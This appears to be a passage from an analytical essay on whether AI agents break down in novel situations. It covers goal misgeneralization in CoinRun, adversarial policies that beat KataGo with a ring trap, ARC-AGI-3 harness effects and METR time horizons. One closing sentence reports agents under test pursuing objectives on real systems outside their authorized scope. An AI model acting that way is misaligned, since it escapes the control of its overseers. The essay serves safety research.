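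*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a post, objects that error-incoherence measures only the share of a model's error that is random. A model that almost never errs could score near 1 if its few errors were random, but that score would hardly make it safe. The post adds that bias can come from a lack of ability as well as from a wrong goal. For example, a taxi that always tries the same false street has high bias but no hidden aim. In a reply, the researchers accepted some of the criticism and said they were really measuring whether errors are consistent across attempts.

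Their finding about long tasks is compatible with the unanimous runs in METR's data, because METR records each run as a success or a failure. An agent that fails ten times in ten different ways has a unanimous record even though its errors are highly inconsistent.

The split also shows what repetition can and can't repair. Averaging a model's answers reduces variance and leaves bias alone. With a bias² of 4 and a variance of 16, averaging 16 independent answers has this effect:

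| Answers averaged | Bias² | Variance | Total error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 16 | 20 | 80% |
| 16 | 4 | 1 | 5 | 20% |

Hägele and colleagues confirmed with o4-mini that variance falls in proportion to the number of answers. They doubt this would help much in the real world, because an agent there usually can't undo an action and try again.

If errors on long tasks are mostly random, an AI is less likely to persistently pursue a goal that nobody trained it for, and accidents become the greater concern. Hägele and colleagues imagine an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, and the reactor melts down. They still worry about systems trained on a badly chosen goal, because more capable models will pursue such a goal more consistently.

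Random errors have one advantage for safety. Sohl-Dickstein argues that an incoherent system would show its faults at every stage of development, while a coherent one with the wrong goal might seem cooperative until its goal conflicted with human interests. However, testers may never see an accident that happens once in a million runs.

### Goals may be bundles too

An agent might behave erratically because its goals depend on the situation. Quintin Pope and Alex Turner think that human values are many separate influences on decisions, which they call *shards*, according to *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (Center for Human-Compatible AI, 2022). Each shard forms through reward and becomes active in certain contexts. If a friend's smile is rewarding, the brain strengthens the thoughts that led to it, such as the decision to meet the friend or tell a joke, and these later influence behaviour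 in similar situations.

*Shard Theory*, a later review, repeats the example of a baby who likes juice and gradually learns to grab the pouch, look for it and keep track of where it might be. It adds that the same account might apply to AI systems, since developers often train them by reward too. A shard is thus the goal-related counterpart of a heuristic in a bundle.

On this view, the CoinRun agent had learned several tendencies that agreed in training, rather than one goal that it misunderstood. Some evidence for this comes from the agent's two parts, an *actor* that chooses moves and a *critic* that estimates future reward. Langosco and colleagues found that the two had learned different stand-ins for the coin.

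Shard theory supports the brittleness argument to the extent that an unfamiliar situation activates competing drives, or none, and disrupts a long plan. But a drive can be active almost everywhere. People pursue money or status for decades in places very different from where they first learned to want them. The theory as first published gave no mathematical definition of a shard, so it doesn't predict which drives in a trained network would be active this broadly.

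### Superhuman players with a blind spot

An AI can be strong despite gaps in its competence. KataGo, the strongest freely available program for the board game Go, plays far better than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a second program solely to beat KataGo. This adversary gets KataGo to form a large ring of stones, then captures the whole ring because KataGo doesn't detect the danger in time. Training the adversary took less than 14% of the computation used to train KataGo. The adversary loses to human amateurs, but human experts who learn its strategy can use it to beat KataGo.

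Unlike a pure predictor, KataGo combines a network with a search program. The network suggests moves and estimates who will win, and the search program plays out possible continuations before choosing a move. The search uses the true rules of Go, so a wrong model of what each move does can't explain these losses. The weakness is in judging positions, and more search reduces it but doesn't eliminate it.

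*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defences. KataGo's developer had already added examples of the ring attack to its training. The researchers also trained a defender and an attacker in turn for nine rounds, and they built a Go program with a different type of network. In each case, a newly trained adversary learned to win.

| KataGo's defence | Search steps per move | Games won by an adversary |
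|---|---|---|
| None | 4,096 | 97% |
| None | 10 million | 72% |
| Examples of attacks (December 2023) | 512 | 91% |
| Examples of attacks (May 2024) | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |

The rows involve different adversaries. Most used variations on the ring that look much alike to a person, but the one that won 91% of games used a new trick in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones. The adversary that won 81% of games after nine rounds of defence used less than 5% of the defender's training computation.

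An opponent who didn't know about the ring would still lose to KataGo every time. The program's blind spot limits it only when someone finds and uses it. An AI with serious gaps could likewise overpower people who hadn't discovered them. Defenders might find such gaps in advance by attacking a copy of the system, as these researchers did. Criminals could search a useful AI for gaps in the same way, so brittleness also creates a risk.

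### Does broader training remove the weakness?

The last premise of the brittleness argument is that later systems will have the same weakness, but in CoinRun a little variety in training reduced it. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of training levels, the agent became much more likely to go for it in the test. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of a level learned to find them anywhere in the level. *CoinRun* (2023) describes an agent that corrected its goal by continuing to learn in the changed levels, without further information about reward.

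This remedy has had limited success in Go, where training against known attacks taught KataGo to resist those attacks but left it vulnerable to variations. The results probably differ because the CoinRun test placed the coin at random, while a Go adversary searches for whatever the training missed. Broader training should therefore make failures rarer in everyday use well before it removes the ones that a determined opponent can find.

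More varied training may also improve an AI's competence before it corrects its goals. Each CoinRun training level had a new layout of obstacles, and this variety made the agent good at running and jumping in levels it had never seen. It didn't teach the agent that the coin mattered, because the coin was always at the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues list training diverse enough to produce robust abilities as one of the conditions for goal misgeneralization. If developers vary the obstacles an AI meets more than they vary what counts as success, its competence in unfamiliar situations will improve faster than its tendency to pursue the intended goal. The protection that brittleness gave will then disappear before the AI has reliably learned that goal.

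## Do current AI agents break down in novel situations?

How much protection brittleness still gives depends on how brittle today's AI agents are, but most of the evidence so far comes from small networks built for one task. An agent is a language model that runs in a loop. It chooses an action, such as a computer command, other software carries it out, and the model reads the result before choosing again. The taxi network got no such feedback when it drove off the map.

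### What agents have that small predictors lack

Five differences matter most. Each could repair some of the failures seen in small networks, and each leaves others in place:

- Agents observe their surroundings again after each action. An agent that can read the street sign has no need to work out its position from a list of moves, as the taxi network did. But seeing the state does not supply the rules, and the chess network that received the whole position still made some illegal moves.
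- Agents keep a record of what they have done. This could help on long tasks, where even leading models lose track of simple variables. A wrong note can also carry a mistake forward.
- Agents write out their reasoning, which gets round the limit set by a fixed number of layers. Writing does not guarantee that a model will use what it represents, and some reasoning models from 2025 still failed to apply the layout of a grid of words.
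- Agents use tools. A program can search for a route exactly where a network would rely on approximate rules, but only if the model describes the problem to it correctly.
- Developers train agents partly by trial and error, so the training includes the consequences of an agent's own mistakes. Shortest taxi routes contain no mistakes to learn from. Trial and error covers only the environments that developers build, though, and the CoinRun agent learned the wrong goal this way.

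A determined opponent is a separate problem, as KataGo's losses to other programs showed.

### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 tests most of these abilities together. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs AI benchmarks and competitions, released it in March 2026 (*ARC-AGI-3*, 2026). It consists of 135 hand-made games on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. A player can use up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. The prompt tells a model that it is playing a game and that its goal is to win, but not what winning means or what any key does. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols. Later levels combine rules from earlier ones.

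The foundation keeps 110 of the games private and uses 55 of those, the semi-private set, to test commercial models. Ten members of the public tried each game, and a game qualified only if at least two of them finished every level. This is what the foundation means when it says that humans can solve 100% of the games. But OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games, which are the easier ones.

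The score measures how quickly a player learns as well as whether it wins. If people who finish a level need a median of *h* actions and the model needs *a*, the model scores

(*h* / *a*)²

for that level, up to a cap slightly above the human level. A model that needs twice as many actions as people gets 25%, and one that needs five times as many gets 4%, at which point the foundation stops the run. Thinking costs nothing, because only moves in the game count. Later levels carry more weight. In a game with five levels, a model that finished the first three at human speed and then got stuck would score (1 + 2 + 3) / 15, or 40%, and one that finished only the first would score about 7%.

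Leading models scored well below that at release. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* gives 0.37% as the best result under the original rule, which compared models with the second-best of the ten human testers. The foundation switched to the median in April, which raised the best score to 0.50%.

| Model | Harness | Score on the semi-private games |
|---|---|---|
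| Claude Opus 4.6 (at release, rescored) | Standard | 0.50% |
| GPT-5.5 | Standard | 0.43% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (by July) | Standard | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 (July) | Standard | 30.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | Standard | 62.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | Provider's own context management | 99.9% |

A *harness* is the software that connects a model to the game and controls how much of the past the model can see. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports compare Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although the scores come from different harnesses. On the standard harness, Sol scored 7.8% and Astra scored 62.7%, which is still a very large rise for a few months.

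### A player that forgets what it has worked out

Astra's two scores come from the same model playing the same games, so the 37-point gap must come mostly from what the model could retain between moves. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the standard harness keeps only the notes the model chooses to write. The other harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning and uses *compaction*, which replaces old parts of a long record with a summary.

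OpenAI had found the same effect in GPT-5.6 Sol. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to interpret the game afresh each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. If each of a screen's 4,096 cells takes one character, that limit allows about 42 screens, and some games last hundreds of moves. When OpenAI retained the reasoning and enabled compaction, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI sells the model and had a reason to look for a higher score, but its explanation is plausible and fits Astra's results.

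This looks like the taxi network's trouble with localization, except that the taxi network's map was in its weights, so it could lose its position and still have the map. An agent in a new game has to discover the rules as it plays, and its discoveries exist only in its record of the game. The current screen shows where the pieces are, but if the harness drops the record, the agent can lose the rules. A low score on such a harness is therefore weak evidence that a model can't build a coherent model of a new world, though it is good evidence that the model didn't keep one in the notes it was free to write.

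Astra's scores at different levels of reasoning effort support this reading. On the standard harness, its score rose from 17.5% at low effort to 62.7% at maximum effort, but it was 35.2% with effort set to none. Perhaps a model without private reasoning works through more of the problem in its visible reply, which the harness keeps. With the provider's context management, Astra scored at least 96.7% at every setting, including none. There should be little hidden reasoning to preserve with effort set to none, so a fuller record of past moves probably accounts for much of the gain at that setting.

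Memory doesn't fully explain the difference in scores. With both settings on, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 38.3% on games that were easier than those on which Astra scored above 96%.

An agent's score can also reflect human knowledge built into its harness. *ARC-AGI-3* describes a harness that a team at Duke University built while working on a few public games. It raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0.0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but left it at 0.0% on another. François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, rules out harnesses made for the benchmark but accepts general settings that any customer can switch on, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. By that standard, Astra's 99.9% is a fair result.

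### True local effect, false world model

ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examines 160 replays and reasoning records from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 to find what the models got wrong, which scores don't show. It calls the most common failure "True Local Effect, False World Model", meaning that the models noticed what an action did but didn't combine such observations into rules for the game. In one game, Opus 4.7 worked out by its fourth move that one key rotates a bucket, and by its sixth that another key dips the bucket in paint. It never combined the two actions to copy the target pattern, and it scored 0%.

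That comes close to a bundle of heuristics formed during play, in which each rule is correct but unconnected to the others. A second kind of failure came from training. The models treated unfamiliar games as if they were Tetris, Frogger or Breakout and wasted moves on actions that would make sense in those games.

Success could also be misleading, because an agent can finish a first level with a wrong model of the game, much as a sequence predictor can make legal moves on a taxi ride with a wrong model of the streets. In another game, Opus 4.7 finished the first level in 37 actions on the mistaken theory that a click teleports its character. That level was forgiving, but the second required pushing objects, and Opus 4.7 kept its theory and never recovered.

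Some of these failures may have come from the harness, which discarded the model's earlier reasoning. A model that cannot see that reasoning will struggle to connect what it learned on different moves. ARC Prize published its analysis before OpenAI reported this problem. ARC Prize also used AI coding agents to find the patterns, and a person checked the findings by hand. *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds* (2026) recorded people thinking aloud as they worked out the same games, which may offer a better comparison.

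### World models written down

Astra's replays look very different. It kept short notes in a private shorthand. One of them, "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west", is a complete record of the player's state: its position, its direction and that it was carrying nothing. Other notes listed what each control does, or a sequence of changes to make. With the provider's context management, Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels.

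ARC Prize also ran Astra in a harness that let it write and run programs. In a maze game with guards, it wrote a route-finder, then added rules for combat, a model of how the patrols move and a program that compared its predictions with what appeared on the screen. Explicit records like these had already helped much simpler systems. *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (2025) describes a program that used a graph to track the states it had reached and significantly outperformed the language models of the time on an early version of the benchmark.

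So an agent can have a coherent world model even if the network inside it does not. The states and transitions can be stored in a file, where the agent can check them against events and correct them. Where the model is stored makes little difference to how dangerous the agent is. ARC Prize does not report whether Astra's moves depend on its notes, but a researcher could find out by changing one entry and seeing whether its next move changes, much as Beckmann and colleagues teleported the taxi.

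### How new are the games?

The format has been public since a preview in 2025, so developers could have trained models on many similar games. *ARC-AGI-3* argues that something like this happened with the two earlier versions of the benchmark. In one test, Google's Gemini 3 used the benchmark's code for colours in its reasoning, although the prompt did not mention it.

Claude Opus 5's results are some evidence of the same thing. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* describes how it did on Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning. Opus 5 improved on Opus 4.8 by far less on Witness than on ARC-AGI-3. It stated the hidden rules of a puzzle with common mechanics before its first move, but scored below Opus 4.8 on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thinks this pattern is consistent with training on similar games, but a single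 private test can't show whether Anthropic did this. The same doubt applies to Astra, though the semi-private games were new to it and were designed to differ from the public ones.

Even a fair score of 99.9% would be evidence about only a narrow kind of novelty. As ARC Prize notes, the games are deterministic and have closed-ended rules and goals. They also don't advance until the player acts, and a mistake usually wastes only a few moves. An agent that met an unfamiliar situation while carrying out a harmful plan might have none of these advantages.

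### A familiar task with one thing changed

An agent at work usually operates in a familiar environment with one unexpected detail, unlike a player in a strange game. Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested this situation in *When Successful Strategies Fail*, using agents that carry out tasks by typing commands into a computer. They started from a task that GPT-5.5 had completed and identified an assumption its solution relied on, such as being able to save files in a certain folder. Then they changed the computer so that the assumption was false, checked that the task was still possible, and gave the task to seven models without mentioning the change.

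This resembles a closed street more than the taxi detours did, because the environment itself has changed and the agent discovers the change only when something fails. The table shows the percentage of runs that succeeded on an easier and a harder set of tasks.

| Model | Easier tasks | With a hidden change | Harder tasks | With a hidden change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 97.0 | 74.5 | 88.8 | 79.7 |
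| GPT-5.4-mini | 94.5 | 61.9 | 75.9 | 46.6 |
| Kimi-2.6 | 92.7 | 74.7 | 73.8 | 61.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 89.4 | 74.2 | 66.0 | 54.0 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 78.6 | 29.4 | 28.0 | 13.3 |
| Grok-4.20 | 71.9 | 35.5 | 40.0 | 16.6 |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 64.5 | 23.6 | 21.1 | 6.9 |

Every model did worse after the change, but none collapsed as the shortest-path taxi networks did. Performance on the original tasks did not reliably predict how well a model would adapt. GPT-5.4-mini beat DeepSeek-V4-Flash on the easier original tasks but scored 12 points lower than it after the change.

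GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% on the unfamiliar games but succeeded in about three-quarters of the altered computer tasks. The harness and the scoring rule explain part of the difference. But an agent can also use what it knows about computers to get around a locked folder, while it has no similar knowledge to help with a game whose rules it has never seen. Both are novel situations, but a model's performance in one is weak evidence of how it will perform in the other.

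Singh and colleagues kept only changes that broke the original solution, so the drop in success does not measure how often ordinary changes make agents fail. They also kept only tasks that GPT-5.5 could still complete at least once, which favours GPT-5.5 in the comparison.

### Noticing a change and finding its cause

When Singh and colleagues gave the models a description of the change in advance, without saying how to deal with it, the models recovered 72% of the lost success on average. Most of the difficulty was therefore in identifying what had changed. With that information, the models could usually plan around the change, which a network with a fixed and faulty map could not do.

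The researchers then had GPT-5.5 label each step of the runs to find where adaptation failed. GPT-5.5 recognised that something was wrong in 81% of runs, and Grok-4.20 in 80%. But GPT-5.5 identified the cause in 79% and changed its strategy in 78%, compared with 55% and 47% for Grok-4.20. The weaker models more often repeated the action that had just failed. More reasoning helped some of them. GPT-5.4-mini's success on altered tasks rose from 41.5% at low effort to 61.9% at high effort, though Kimi-2.6 did best at medium effort.

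Training on altered tasks helped too. Ordinary trial-and-error training raised the success rate of a small model, Qwen3-8B, from 36% to 57% on unchanged tasks but only from 7% to 11% on altered ones. When half of the training tasks contained a hidden change, its success rate on new altered tasks reached 28% to 30%, with the same number of training tasks and no loss on unchanged ones. This matches the taxi and Othello findings that a network learns to handle what its training data require it to handle. On a harder set of altered tasks, success rose only from 2.7% to at most 5.0%, so this kind of variety did not solve the problem in general.

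Conditions can also change in the middle of a task. *From Task Solving to Robust Real-World Adaptation in LLM Agents* (2026) uses a grid puzzle where the rules can shift, hazards can spread and the agent can be teleported partway through. Five leading models showed a clear gap between solving the puzzle in stable conditions and coping with these disruptions. *From Failures to Supervision* (2026) similarly disrupts agents that plan a robot's actions, by moving an object the robot needs or making an action fail, but always leaves recovery possible.

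Observation and memory help less when the information is wrong. *AgentPerturb* (2026) altered users' requests, written procedures, context carried over from earlier steps, and tool descriptions. The ten models rarely questioned an altered input and frequently passed on corrupted information without checking it. An agent that relies on its notes can therefore lose its place because of a bad note, just as the taxi network did because of a noisy signal.

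### How long can an agent keep going?

METR measures a model's endurance by its 50% time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, based on how long the task takes a skilled person. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, from January 2026, gave GPT-5 a horizon of 214 minutes, though METR later corrected its figures for recent models, lowering them by up to 20%. By May, METR estimated a horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. METR considers estimates above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so it can't reliably measure the latest models with them.

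A plan that allows no second try needs an agent that succeeds more than half the time. If the risk of failure were constant, the tasks an agent completes 80% of the time would be about a third as long as those it completes half the time. A mixture of easy and hard tasks widens the gap. In the earlier example of such a mixture, average success falls to 80% at about 23 steps and to 50% at about 111, nearly five times as many.

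Time horizons show that errors no longer accumulate fast enough to stop agents after a few minutes, whether because agents make fewer mistakes or correct more of them. But they are weak evidence of how well agents handle novel situations, because a long task can consist entirely of familiar steps.

There is also evidence from outside the benchmarks. In 2026, agents under test pursued objectives on real computer systems outside their authorized scope, as METR reported in August. They stayed effective on systems their testers had not prepared for them, which counts against the idea that an agent fails as soon as it leaves its intended setting. It doesn't show that they had a coherent internal model of those systems, because a large bundle of heuristics with good feedback might have done as well. Networked computers are among the most familiar settings for a language model, a failed command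 usually returns an error message, and an agent can often try something else.
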